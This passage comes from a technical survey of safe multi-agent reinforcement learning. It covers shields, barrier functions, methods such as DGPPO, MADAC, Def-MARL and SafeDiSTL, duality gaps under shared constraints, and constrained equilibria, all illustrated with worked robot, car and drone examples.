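The central shield raised the reward in three of the four mazes. Collisions carried a penalty of 30, which explains some of the gain, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that unsafe actions may also destabilise learning. Agents earned less reward with factored shields than with the central shield in every maze, which the researchers attribute to delays at the borders. In two navigation tasks with four agents, training without a shield caused about 207 collisions in one task and about 14,419 in the other over 20,000 episodes, while training with factored shields caused none. In the task with more collisions, the unshielded agents earned more reward than the shielded ones.

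Central and factored shields both compare the actions of several agents before any agent acts. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, split a central shield into separate shields that agents can apply alone. According to *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), their procedure starts in each situation from one joint action known to be safe. It then adds an action to an agent's permitted list only if every combination of permitted actions remains safe and each agent can still tell the shield's state from its own observations.

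For the two cars at the junction, the procedure could start with both cars waiting and then allow the first car to enter, but it could not then allow the second to enter too. The separate shields therefore permit only two of the three safe joint actions, and if the first car never goes, neither does the second. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding* addresses this loss of safe actions by certifying several sets of local rules in advance and letting the agents learn which set yields the most reward. At the junction, one set could give priority to the first car and another to the second.

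The same paper discusses a method that orders the agents and lets each rely only on guarantees from those before it. The two robots in the corridor then can't both assume that the other will brake. The first must be safe without that assumption, so the last row of the table of gaps applies to it. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) continues the work on shields for agents that see only part of the state.

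### Backup policies and barrier functions

Engineers can avoid computing a whole safe region if they have a backup policy, a simple rule that keeps the agents safe when they start from any of many states. Before each step, a safety filter simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy. It allows the action if the simulated agents stay safe and otherwise switches to the backup policy, which must still work because the filter simulated it before allowing the last action.

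Suppose the backup policy is full braking and the robots are 5 m apart at full speed. Another 0.1 seconds at that speed leaves 4.6 m, which is enough to stop, so the filter allows it. The next such step would leave 4.2 m, so the filter makes both robots brake, and they stop 0.6 m apart. The simulation has to be accurate until the robots stop. On a wet floor where they can brake at only 0.8 m/s², they together need 5 m to stop, so continuing to 4.6 m makes a collision certain.

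*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes a version in which only some agents switch to the backup policy, so when two robots in a warehouse are about to collide, the other twenty can keep moving. But this version checks all the agents centrally, which limits how many it can handle.

A barrier function turns the boundary of a safe region into a gradual restriction. It assigns each state a number *h* that is zero or more inside the region, and the agents must choose actions that satisfy:

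> *h*(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × *h*(current state), with α above 0 and at most 1

If *h* starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative, so the agents never leave the region. With α = 1, the condition requires only that the next state is in the region. With a smaller α, the agents may use up at most a fraction α of their remaining margin in each step.

For the two robots, *h* can be the gap minus 0.5 m and both braking distances. At 5 m and full speed, *h* is 0.5. Continuing at full speed for 0.1 seconds would lower it to 0.1, which is acceptable if α is 1. If α is 0.3, *h* must stay at or above 0.35, so both robots have to brake at about 0.62 m/s². If α is 0, *h* can never fall, so the robots have to brake fully even from 50 m apart.

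A function qualifies as a barrier only if it accounts for the agents' limited control. The gap minus 0.5 m does not qualify because it ignores speed. With α = 0.3 and a starting gap of 3 m, the two robots can satisfy the barrier condition for four steps, but at a gap of about 1.4 m even full braking no longer satisfies it. The filter then has no permitted action left, as happens with the one-step filter, but it reaches this point earlier.

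### Learning a barrier: DGPPO

Designing a valid barrier for many robots is hard, and using it in a filter requires a model of how they move. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, propose DGPPO, which learns both the barrier and the agents' policies without a known model. DGPPO also avoids using a filter, because when time advances in steps, the barrier condition can be nonlinear in the action, and finding the closest safe action is then much harder than solving a quadratic program.

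DGPPO builds on a theorem about any fixed, deterministic policy. Let *h* be the smallest safety margin that the agents will ever have if they follow this policy from the current state. The future from the next state is part of the future from the current one, so the smallest margin from the next state can't be lower. Following the policy therefore never reduces *h*, which satisfies the barrier condition for any permitted α. If the policy is full braking, *h* is the function from the corridor example.

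A neural network learns to predict *h* from simulated episodes. Each agent's prediction uses only what it senses nearby, and the network can learn to give distant neighbours no weight, so that the prediction changes little as they enter or leave sensing range. DGPPO then updates the policy to improve task performance where a sampled step satisfied the barrier condition, and only to reduce the violation where it did not. Safe steps cannot offset unsafe ones, because DGPPO counts the amount by which a step violates the condition and ignores the margin by which other steps satisfy it.

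Zhang and colleagues tested DGPPO in seven simulated environments, mainly with three agents. With the same settings throughout, it had the best task performance of any method whose safety rate was close to 100 per cent. Consistent with the corridor arithmetic, agents were overcautious when α was 0 and unsafe when it was 1.2, with no significant difference among the values tested in between. In one task, replacing the learned barrier with the raw constraint lowered the safety rate by about 15 per cent.

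The theorem applies to the exact *h*, and the safety guarantee requires the barrier condition to hold in every state. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to achieve with learning and that they have not considered random dynamics. DGPPO also needs twice as many samples as an ordinary algorithm, because it learns *h* from separate episodes in which the agents do not explore. Learning *h* from the exploratory episodes worsened both safety and performance.

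### Learning an invariant set: MADAC

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) gives each agent a safety policy and a task policy. The safety policies ignore reward and work together to keep the team safe. The states from which they can do so forever form a controlled invariant set. Inside this set, the task policies maximise reward, but may choose only joint actions after which the safety policies could still keep the team safe. Outside it, the task policies copy the safety policies.

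To improve the safety policies, the algorithm scores each state by the worst future constraint value, discounted for time. The agents then update in sequence, as in MACPO, each choosing the action with the best score given the others' latest choices. With six agents and five actions each, one round compares 30 actions per state instead of all 15,625 joint actions.

Li and Azizan prove that the invariant set never shrinks during this process and that every task update has at least one permitted action. They also prove that the policies converge to a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy without breaking the shared constraint. The proofs assume finite games and exact calculations.

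Even then, the algorithm may not find the largest safe region. Suppose two robots are too close to stop but would miss each other if both swerved to their right, but not if only one did. If both safety policies start by braking straight ahead, neither robot can improve the outcome alone, so the algorithm leaves this state outside the safe region. The agents then give up reward in a state where they could have been safe, because the algorithm can't distinguish it from states where a collision is unavoidable.

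MADAC, the version for continuous actions, replaces the exact calculations with neural networks, and Li and Azizan state that it does not inherit the strict guarantees. Because it can't list the permitted actions, the theory's hard constraint becomes a soft one in practice, enforced with a Lagrange multiplier for each agent. The multiplier responds to the average safety score over sampled states in the estimated safe region, so safe states can offset unsafe ones, a weakness that Tabas and colleagues also found in the usual penalty.

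In six tasks with simulated robots, MADAC earned much higher returns than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, and by the end of training it had no more violations than either. But early in training on the HalfCheetah tasks, it violated the limits more than MACPO did, because it quickly learnt to run too fast. Some of its advantage in return may come from HASAC, the algorithm it builds on. On the Ant tasks, MADAC also earned far more than the unconstrained HAPPO.

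*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) introduced RESPO, a single-learner method that makes a similar switch between reward and safety when the dynamics are random. RESPO bases the switch on the estimated probability that a policy will enter an unsafe state. In one test, which combines hard and soft constraints, two drones fly through a tunnel, and avoiding the walls and each other ranks above staying close enough to communicate. The ranking is meant to stop the drones from accepting a small risk of collision for better communication, which could happen if each constraint had its own penalty weight instead. Because one learner controls both drones, the test does not cover separate agents that must agree on which constraint to give up.

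### The epigraph form: Def-MARL

A multiplier can never fall when the budget is zero, which makes training increasingly unstable. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, avoid the multiplier by putting a budget on task performance instead. Let *L*(π) be the total task loss of a joint policy, which is the negative of its return, and let *H*(π) be its worst constraint value at any step, with zero or below meaning safe. The original problem is to minimise *L* subject to *H* ≤ 0. Its epigraph form adds a number *z*, the most task loss that the agents may incur:

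> minimise *z* subject to: (minimum over π of max{*H*(π), *L*(π) − *z*}) ≤ 0

The inner problem is to find the policy that minimizes the larger of the two terms for a given *z*. The outer problem is to find the smallest *z* for which that minimum is zero or less. At this *z*, some policy is safe and stays within the allowed loss, and no safe policy has a lower loss.

Suppose the agents can choose among three policies. The fast one has a loss of 2 and violates the safety limit by 0.4. The medium one has a loss of 5 and a safety margin of 0.1, and the slow one has a loss of 9 and a margin of 0.5.

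| *z* | Fast | Medium | Slow | Inner solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 2 | 6 | Fast, but the result is above zero |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 4 | Medium |
| 10 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.5 | Slow |

The smallest acceptable *z* is 5, which selects the medium policy, the best of the safe policies. Measuring safety in centimetres instead of metres would not change this answer, because only the sign of the result matters, whereas a penalty weight would need readjusting.

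The difference in stability arises because a multiplier of 100 makes the safety part of each policy update 100 times as large, whereas *z* is subtracted from the loss. A *z* of 100 therefore affects which of the two terms the agents work on, but not the size of the update.

Def-MARL, the resulting algorithm, trains the agents together on many randomly chosen values of *z*, which each policy receives as an input. During an episode, *z* falls by the loss incurred at each step. After training, each agent searches for the smallest *z* at which its own network predicts no violation. Zhang and colleagues prove, under a technical assumption, that the largest of these values solves the outer problem for the whole team. The agents would have to communicate to find this largest value, but using their own values instead made little difference in the tests.

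The networks make errors, so Def-MARL also requires a safety buffer. In a task where three agents form a line, 93.4 per cent of agents stayed safe with no buffer. With the largest buffer, all of them stayed safe, but the task loss was about a quarter higher. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a slightly smaller buffer, which kept 98.6 per cent of agents safe in this task.

Def-MARL was compared with fixed penalties and with MAPPO-Lagrangian in eight simulated tasks, using the same settings for Def-MARL in all of them. It was about as safe as the most cautious alternatives, and its task loss was close to that of the least cautious. In a corridor task with three goals, agents trained with small penalties left one agent behind, and agents trained with large penalties abandoned the goals.

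Zhang and colleagues found that the official MAPPO-Lagrangian code updates λ with a learning rate of only 10⁻⁷, so λ hardly moves from its starting value. Two of the "Lagrangian" baselines were therefore close to fixed penalties, as the settings of the 2021 experiments had already suggested. When Zhang and colleagues raised the rate to 0.003, λ adapted, but training became unstable. Both results support their criticism of multipliers at a zero budget, though a PID controller, which they did not test, might have done better.

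Their safety rate is the share of agents, not episodes, that stay safe. In the six particle tasks, it was between about 98 and 99 per cent with three agents, so up to about 6 per cent of episodes could have contained a violation. A policy trained with eight agents still kept 99.5 per cent of agents safe in a group of 512, but that leaves an average of two or three unsafe agents per run, so most runs would fail if the whole group had to be safe.

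Zhang and colleagues also flew the learned policies on small Crazyflie drones. In one task, three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover a set of goals, and Def-MARL succeeded from all 16 starting positions. The alternatives used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the drones. A central planner failed every trial until the researchers assigned each drone a goal, and then succeeded in 87.5 per cent. Separate planners with assigned goals succeeded in 62.5 per cent. Def-MARL also succeeded in all nine trials with seven drones.

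In the other task, two drones had to keep a moving target in view. With Def-MARL, they lost sight of it for 85.5 time steps on average, compared with 206 with the central planner and 251 with the separate planners. The drones stayed safe in every trial with both Def-MARL and the central planner, but in only 43.75 per cent of trials with the separate planners. The advantage of learning over central planning in this task was therefore in performance, not safety.

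With 16 successes in 16 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 17 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The formal guarantee requires an optimal policy and exact value estimates, and Def-MARL's model excludes noise, disturbances and communication delays. The method also does not protect agents during training, when they learn where the safe region ends by leaving it in a simulator. A shield built on a correct model prevents collisions from the start of training.

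## Constraints shared between agents, and agents with competing goals

Whether robots keep a minimum distance apart, or a team stays under a cap on its total cost, depends on what several agents do, so the designer has to decide which agents must meet the constraint. Suppose two warehouse robots use the same busy aisle. Each trip through it adds 1 to the cost, and their combined limit is 10 trips an hour. The first robot earns 20*x* − *x*² from *x* trips and the second earns 12*x* − *x*², so both gain less from each further trip.

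If each robot has its own budget of 5 trips, they earn 75 and 35, 110 in total. With one team budget of 10, they can make 7 and 3 trips and earn 118. Under separate budgets, a robot cannot transfer unused trips to the one that would gain more from them. However, each robot can check its own budget without knowing what the other is doing, and if both stay within their budgets, the team limit is also met. Under a team budget, the number of trips one robot can make depends on how many the other makes.

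Some costs do not divide into budgets for individual agents. If three robots carry a payload and it hits a shelf, there is one collision and no obvious way to determine how much each robot contributed to it.

### Why an equal penalty can cause deadlock

The simplest solution is to give every agent the same penalty. *SafeDiSTL* illustrates the drawback with an example of three robots pushing a payload towards an obstacle. To get past, one robot has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards. An equal penalty discourages all three from what they were doing, even the two that were pushing correctly. If all three hold back, the payload stops in front of the obstacle. This prevents further violations but leaves the task unfinished, and a robot that starts pushing again on its own risks another penalty.

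In principle, an equal penalty still steers each robot correctly on average, because each robot's actions change the expected team cost. But the penalty varies with what the other two robots did, so a robot needs many episodes to detect its own effect. If the team is over budget in the meantime, the Lagrange multiplier keeps rising and makes all three more cautious.

SafeDiSTL divides the cost by influence instead. It tracks the worst violation so far in an episode and adds a cost only when a later step exceeds it. If the payload intrudes on the clearance around an obstacle by 1, 3, 2 and 4 cm in successive steps, the costs are 1, 2, 0 and 1, which add up to the worst intrusion, 4 cm.

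The algorithm then calculates how strongly a small change in each robot's action at that step would have changed the episode's worst margin, including through delayed effects. This requires a differentiable simulator. If the sensitivities for three robots are 6, 3 and 1, the robots receive 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the cost. Each share is then multiplied by three, the number of robots, so a cost of 2 gives penalties of 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6, which average 2, before the multiplier is applied. Each robot learns from its own share, while the team's multiplier still responds to the undivided cost.

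The sensitivity measures the size of a robot's influence but not its direction, so a robot pulling the payload away from the obstacle can receive as large a share of the cost as one pushing it closer. The robots have to learn the difference during training. The researchers also acknowledge that the divided costs can bias the policy update, even though they add up to the team cost.

They tested the method with six random seeds per task. In the transport task, three agents push a package around obstacles to a goal. In the navigation task, four agents pass through two rows of obstacles while staying close enough together to communicate. The table gives percentages of test episodes, and its transport results are for the task with one obstacle. "Equal split" is a version of SafeDiSTL that divides the same cost equally.

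| Method | Transport: reached goal | Transport: no violation | Transport: both | Navigation: reached goal | Navigation: no violation | Navigation: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, which ignores cost | 75.7 | 10.4 | 8.8 | 51.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| MACPO | 0.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 31.3 | 4.4 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 | 33.4 | 7.0 | 53.0 | 56.6 | 32.8 |
| Equal split | 0.5 | 74.4 | 0.2 | 54.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
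| SafeDiSTL | 42.2 | 82.0 | 35.6 | 71.9 | 54.7 | 43.9 |

The equal split is the most informative comparison, because MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian also differ from SafeDiSTL in how they measure cost and in giving each agent its own network. This version of MAPPO-Lagrangian also resets its multipliers, which can keep its penalties weak. In the transport task, the equal split produced the predicted deadlock. The package usually stayed clear of the obstacle but almost never reached the goal. In the navigation task, agents with the equal split often reached the goal but nearly always broke the communication limit. When the violation was counted at every step instead of only when it reached a new maximum, the equal split kept within the limit in 90.4 per cent of episodes but reached the goal in only 12.6 per cent.

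SafeDiSTL's advantage in the transport task shrinks as obstacles are added. With three obstacles, it reached the goal without a violation in 3.5 per cent of episodes, against 2.2 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. It avoided violations in 17.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 21.2 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 62.2 per cent for the equal split, which never reached the goal.

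In the third task, by contrast, the equal split completed more trips than SafeDiSTL. Six agents control how many vehicles enter a central traffic region, which becomes congested above about 8,786 vehicles. The equal split completed 78.6 per cent as many trips as MAPPO, compared with 71.4 per cent for SafeDiSTL, 47.6 per cent for MACPO and 42.5 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian. The last three nearly eliminated overcrowding, and the equal split had almost as little as SafeDiSTL. One possible reason for the equal split's strong result is that each vehicle adds one to the same total, whichever agent admits it, so there is less to gain from working out which agent was responsible.

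Updating the multiplier with Adam, an optimiser that rescales its own steps, raised the equal split's goal rate in the one-obstacle transport task from 0.5 to 8.4 per cent. In the traffic task, it made the equal split behave almost exactly like MAPPO, including the overcrowding. All these results come from simulations. The researchers note that the gradients SafeDiSTL needs may be hard to obtain when robots are in frequent contact with objects, although extra simulation runs can approximate them.

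### The duality gap when agents act independently

With several agents, there may be no multiplier at which the best policy within the budget is also the best policy for the penalised reward, even if the shared cost is divided well.

Here is a constructed example. Two robots can each lift a crate or wait. If both lift, they earn 2 and the cost is 1. If only one lifts, they earn 0 and the cost is still 1. If both wait, they earn and cost nothing. The budget is an expected cost of 0.5. The last column of the table is the return minus λ times the cost, with λ = 2:

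| Joint policy | Both lift | Only one lifts | Return | Cost | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never lift | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each lifts 29% of the time, independently | 9% | 41% | 0.17 | 0.5 | −0.83 |
| Both lift on a shared coin toss | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always lift | 100% | 0% | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Robots that randomise independently can earn at most about 0.17 within the budget, because more than four fifths of the cost comes from rounds in which only one robot lifts. With a shared coin toss, they can earn 1. They can do this without communicating, either by following a random sequence agreed in advance or by using a shared clock and lifting in every second round.

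The Lagrangian method cannot find the best independent policy. The highest-scoring policy is to always lift if λ is below 2, even though this costs twice the budget, and to never lift if λ is above 2. At exactly 2, these two policies tie and score much higher than the best independent policy. The Lagrangian adds λ times the budget to the score, so its value at λ = 2 is 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the lowest upper bound on the return that any λ gives. Independent robots reach a return of only 0.17, so the duality gap is about 0.83.

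At the critical value of the Lagrange multiplier, the best mixture of routes was one of the optimal policies for the single robot choosing between a shortcut and a detour, but here the best mixture is not optimal.

Robots that learn separately can also get stuck even when λ is far from its critical value. If the other robot lifts with probability *q*, lifting raises a robot's expected reward by 2*q*. It adds to the expected cost only when the other robot waits, so it is worthwhile when 2*q* > λ(1 − *q*). If both robots lift 95 per cent of the time, neither gains by lifting less unless λ exceeds 38. If both lift 5 per cent of the time, neither gains by lifting more unless λ falls below about 0.11. The team can therefore go through a long period of violation followed by a long period of doing nothing. If both robots always lift, no value of λ gives either one a reason to stop, because the other's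 lift already incurs the full cost.

### Why one agent has no gap

For a single agent, the gap disappears under standard conditions, chiefly that some policy stays strictly within the budget. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that the problem can then be written as a linear program whose variables are how often the agent takes each action in each state. Return and cost are both linear in these frequencies, and any average of two achievable sets of frequencies is also achievable.

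This last property does not hold for agents that act independently. The robots can achieve both "never lift" and "always lift", but independent choices cannot produce the average of the two, in which the robots lift together half the time and never alone. A central controller choosing both robots' actions could produce it. Treating a team as one large agent therefore removes the gap, but the separate agents may be unable to carry out the solution.

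*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) gave the first proof that this matters for a broad class of games, called potential games. In a potential game, when one agent alone changes its policy, a single function shared by all agents changes by exactly as much as that agent's return. The class includes cooperative team games and some games with individual rewards, such as drivers choosing routes through traffic.

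In their example, two agents each choose a cautious or a risky action. They receive a reward of 3 if both are cautious, 4 if both are risky and 2 otherwise. Only the risky pair incurs a cost, which is 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. The best independent policies earn about 3.09, while the Lagrangian bound is 3.5. At the critical value of the Lagrange multiplier, the cautious pair and the risky pair both maximise the penalised reward, so a Lagrangian algorithm may return the risky pair, which breaks the limit. Such a gap does not always occur, and Alatur and colleagues note that Lagrangian methods had done well in earlier experiments with cooperating agents.

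*Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (Feng, Dorothy and Fu, 2025) claims that the gap disappears if every agent can always bring the shared cost below the limit, whatever the others do. The lifting robots do not meet this condition. The agents in the example with the cautious and risky actions do, since either can prevent all cost by being cautious, but their gap is still 0.41. The proof assumes that the average of two achievable distributions of episodes is also achievable, which again holds only for agents that can coordinate their random choices.

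Feng and colleagues prove that the expected excess over the limit shrinks towards zero as training continues, but this theorem also appears to fail here. As λ rises and falls, their algorithm can alternate between the risky pair and the cautious pair. It draws its final policy at random from those it used in training, so about half the time it could pick one that exceeds the limit.

In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent updates its own multiplier, and the team chooses actions using the average. If one agent's multiplier is 4 and the other's is 0, both use 2, so the agent that met its limit becomes more cautious and the one that broke its limit is penalised only half as much as its own multiplier would require. The paper still relies on the single-agent proof for its claim that there is no duality gap. That proof applies if the team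 chooses its joint action as one agent would, but not if the agents randomise independently.

*Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) analyses the average violation over all training episodes, which a multiplier can control despite the gap. It assumes that some joint policy meets every limit with room to spare. The multiplier starts at zero, and each episode adds β/√*K* times the violation, where *K* is the number of episodes and β sets the step size. The average violation is therefore at most the final multiplier divided by β√*K*. With β = 1, 10,000 episodes and a final multiplier of 5, this bound is 0.05. But the lifting robots could satisfy the bound by always lifting for half of their training and never lifting for the other half, so the bound gives no assurance about the final policy.

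### Searching for an equilibrium directly

Alatur and colleagues avoid multipliers by having agents change their policies one at a time. Starting from a joint policy within the budget, each agent computes its best response that keeps the team within the budget, and the agent with the most to gain switches to its response. This repeats until no agent can gain much. The resulting joint policy is approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, counting only changes that respect the constraint.

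A Nash equilibrium can still be a poor result for a team. If neither of the lifting robots lifts at the start, neither gains by lifting alone, so the process stops at a return of zero. If each starts by lifting 10 per cent of the time, the first to move raises its rate to 44 per cent and uses up the budget. The other cannot lift more, and the return stays at 0.09, about half of what independent robots could achieve.

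Agents that do not know the environment also have to learn it from samples. Alatur and colleagues prove a bound on the number of samples. Each time the permitted error is halved, this bound grows about eightfold if the agents can query a simulator in any state, and about 32-fold if they have to stay within the budget while they explore.

Agents that take turns updating their policies must coordinate during training. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) presents an algorithm that avoids this by letting agents update at the same time. Each agent observes only the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and the common cost. In each round, the algorithm adds a term to both the objective and the constraint that penalizes moving away from the current joint policy. This replaces one intractable problem with a series of easier ones. Under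 some technical conditions, the agents approach a constrained Nash equilibrium. The method requires every agent to have the same cost function, and the paper leaves games with different cost functions for future work.

### Competing for a shared limit

Most of the experiments described so far reward the agents as a team, including the tests of MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian, MADAC, Def-MARL and SafeDiSTL. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues gave each agent its own reward, as did Tabas and colleagues, but each agent pursued its own goal and had nothing to gain from another agent's violation. Jordan and colleagues did simulate agents with individual interests, in a model of a pollution tax and a small energy market. For agents that compete more directly, the evidence is mostly theoretical, and Kushwaha and colleagues note that these settings need new definitions of a solution.

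The usual definition is the generalised Nash equilibrium, the kind of constrained equilibrium that Alatur and colleagues search for. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) applies it to agents that must avoid colliding. It is called "generalised" because one agent's actions change what the others are allowed to do. Li and Azizan deal with the same dependence in cooperative games, where every update by one agent changes the updates open to the rest.

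If the two warehouse robots compete for the 10 trips through the aisle, many outcomes are equilibria. Suppose the first robot does best with 10 trips and the second with 6. Any division of all 10 trips that gives the first robot at least 4 is stable, because neither robot can gain by making fewer trips and neither may make more. The outcome can depend entirely on which robot claimed its trips first.

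Researchers often narrow the choice by giving all agents the same multiplier for the shared constraint. *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery* (2026) calls the result a variational equilibrium and adopts it because it settles which multipliers to use and makes the problem tractable. For the robots, the shared multiplier is a penalty of 6 per trip, and they make 7 and 3 trips. Under linear constraints, the game in *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* has the same equilibrium as an unconstrained game in which the agents are penalized at the right rate. Penalties can therefore reproduce a hard limit exactly, but only in games with suitable mathematical structure, which the lifting game lacks.

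A common price is not necessarily fair. If the first robot's rewards are doubled, perhaps only because its owner uses a different unit, it makes 8 trips and the second makes 2. A team's designer can put all rewards on the same scale, but competing owners have no obvious common scale, and each has a reason to overstate the value of its robot's trips.

### Traffic lights and correlated equilibria

A shared signal can help competing agents as well as teams. A correlated equilibrium is a joint policy that may coordinate the agents' random choices, and under which no agent gains by replacing its assigned action with another. *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game* (Chen, Ma and Zhou, 2022) extends this idea to agents with constraints and shows that an algorithm can approximate a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. Computing a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, is intractable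 in general.

They also prove that there is no duality gap, but for a different problem from the lifting robots' problem. They hold the joint policy fixed and ask how much one agent could gain by deviating from it. The result does not imply that separate agents can reach the best team return. Their bound on the number of samples grows with the ninth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 512.

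The two cars at the junction show how a budget affects such an equilibrium. Suppose each car gains 10 for entering, each loses 100 in a collision, and a fair traffic light lets one car enter at a time. If both obey the light, each gains 5 on average and they never collide. With a budget of zero, obeying the light is an equilibrium, because any entry on red would break the limit.

With a budget of 25, it is not. A car that always enters on red collides in half of its encounters, at an expected cost of 50, so that deviation is forbidden. But a car that enters on only half of its red lights has an expected cost of 25, which is allowed, and its return rises to 7.5. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, with constraints, checking only deviations that always replace one action with another is not enough, because an agent may gain from a random deviation that stays within its budget.

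If both cars act on this calculation, they collide in half of their encounters, with a penalty of 50 each. The calculation was correct for each car as long as the other obeyed the light. Their rates of entering on red can total at most 50 per cent, so the more often one car enters on red, the less often the other can.

*Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2023) shows that a constrained correlated equilibrium need not be an equilibrium of the same game without the constraint. The zero-budget light is an example. Entering earns 10 whatever happens, so without a limit on collisions, each car would always enter rather than obey the light.

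It is less clear whose constraints a deviation must respect. Chen and colleagues' definition allows a deviation only if all the agents stay within their limits, but the optimisation problem behind their algorithm checks only the limits of the agent that deviates. The two are equivalent at the junction because both cars have the same cost, but they differ when one agent can gain by pushing another over its limit.

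### When an opponent can push an agent to its limit

Without the traffic light, the car may face a rival that always enters. If a hard constraint forbids any risk of collision, the car always waits. It stays safe, but the rival gets the junction every time and has no reason to change. With an expected-cost budget of 25, the car can enter in a quarter of its encounters, for an average return of 2.5, but it collides each time it enters. With a fixed penalty, it always waits if λ is above 0.1 and always enters if λ is below 0.1. A rival that knows the car's rule can exploit it, because the car gives way more reliably under a stricter limit.

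The problem is worse if the rival can also hit a waiting car. If it does so in 40 per cent of encounters, the waiting car's expected cost is 40, which exceeds its budget of 25, and entering only adds to that cost. Nothing the car could learn would bring its cost within the budget, so a multiplier would keep rising for as long as the rival behaved this way. MACPO would keep taking recovery steps and also fail to meet the budget. Because the car alone cannot make the constraint hold, "hard" can describe only what its algorithm is designed to enforce.

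Several guarantees that hold for cooperating agents therefore fail against an opponent:

| Method | What it needs from the other agents | What an opponent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy updates | Small policy changes, made in sequence | Change its policy abruptly, making the cost estimates out of date |
| Central safety filter | Both robots carry out the corrected joint action | Ignore its part of the correction |
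| Safe region based on joint braking | Both robots brake in time | Keep driving |

A safe region can allow for the worst case, but this leaves the agent with less usable space and less reward, as it did for the robots in the corridor. If the space is narrow enough, no policy is safe against a determined opponent.

*Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The players share a constraint on their expected totals, but each player's state changes only through its own actions. An opponent can therefore affect the other player's reward and use up some of the shared limit, but it cannot push that player into a dangerous state, so the model does not cover cases such as one car forcing another off the road.

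## How constraints change exploration

Agents may fail to find a good safe policy even when one exists and no opponent interferes. They learn only from the actions they take and the states they reach, and a constraint enforced during training changes both. A low return can therefore mean either that the constraint rules out any better policy or that the agents stopped exploring too early.

### Standing still

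A warehouse robot, for example, might start training by driving around at random, which earns a reward of 2 per episode at a cost of 10. With practice it could earn 60 at a cost of 5, which is its whole cost budget. Standing still earns no reward and has no cost. With a multiplier λ on cost, random driving scores 2 − 10λ, skilled driving 60 − 5λ and standing still 0.

Skilled driving beats both random driving and standing still as long as λ is below 12. But the robot cannot drive skilfully yet, and standing still beats random driving once λ exceeds 0.2. At λ = 4, the penalty is therefore far too high for the robot to learn to drive, even though driving would be its best option if it already had the skill. Once the robot stops, its cost is zero and λ falls, but with a learning rate of 0.01 it falls by only 0.05 per update and takes 76 updates to get back to 0.2. By then, the policy may have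 made movement very unlikely.

A fixed penalty for cost left the agent collecting almost nothing in one task from *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a single-agent benchmark built on the video game Doom. In this task, Remedy Rush, the agent walks over health items to collect them and has to avoid harmful ones. The hardest level has 80 harmful items and only 10 health vials, so an agent that has not learnt to steer picks up mostly harmful items. On this level, the agent with the fixed penalty had an average reward of 0.01 and a cost of 0.02. An agent with a PID-controlled multiplier earned a reward of 13.51 at a cost of 5.14, and one that ignored cost earned 53.16 at a cost of 68.27.

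An agent can also pass through a cautious phase and recover. Tomilin and colleagues mapped where the PID agent went on the easiest level. It first bumped into walls, then learnt to roam the map but incurred high costs, then restricted its movements to get within the cost limit, and finally earned high rewards while staying within that limit.

Another test helps separate the effect of the limit from the effect of poor exploration. When the PID agent trained only on the hardest level for 300 million steps, it earned a reward of 6.65 at a cost of 3.89. When it divided the same number of steps equally among the three levels, from easiest to hardest, it earned 18.82 at a cost of 4.90, which is more reward than the 13.51 it earned from 500 million steps on the hardest level alone. The limit therefore allowed a much better policy than direct training found.

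### What updates, filters and safe regions hide

Constrained policy updates can prevent agents from learning a skill that has a high cost only while they are learning it. For example, suppose two drones have a cost limit of 5 and a current cost of 4. Their first attempts to fly through a gap together would raise the expected cost to 8, although a practised pair would bring it down to 3. MACPO rejects any update whose estimated cost exceeds the limit, so the drones can learn the manoeuvre only if some series of small updates keeps the cost at or below 5 at every step. A Lagrange multiplier method would let them exceed the limit for a while. Small updates also keep each new batch of experience similar to the last.

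A safety filter lets the policy propose any action. The agents get no experience of the actions it blocks, but an episode that would have ended in a crash continues, so they see what follows. The filter can also turn different proposals into the same action. Two robots at their minimum distance stay where they are whether they propose to approach by 0.1 or by 0.3, so they cannot learn from experience which proposal would have been better.

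When the safe region is too small, agents cannot detect the return they lose. For example, two robots might be able to pass each other by both swerving right, but if the region excludes the states in which they would have to swerve, they never collect the data that would show it is too small.

### Why cooperation makes exploration harder

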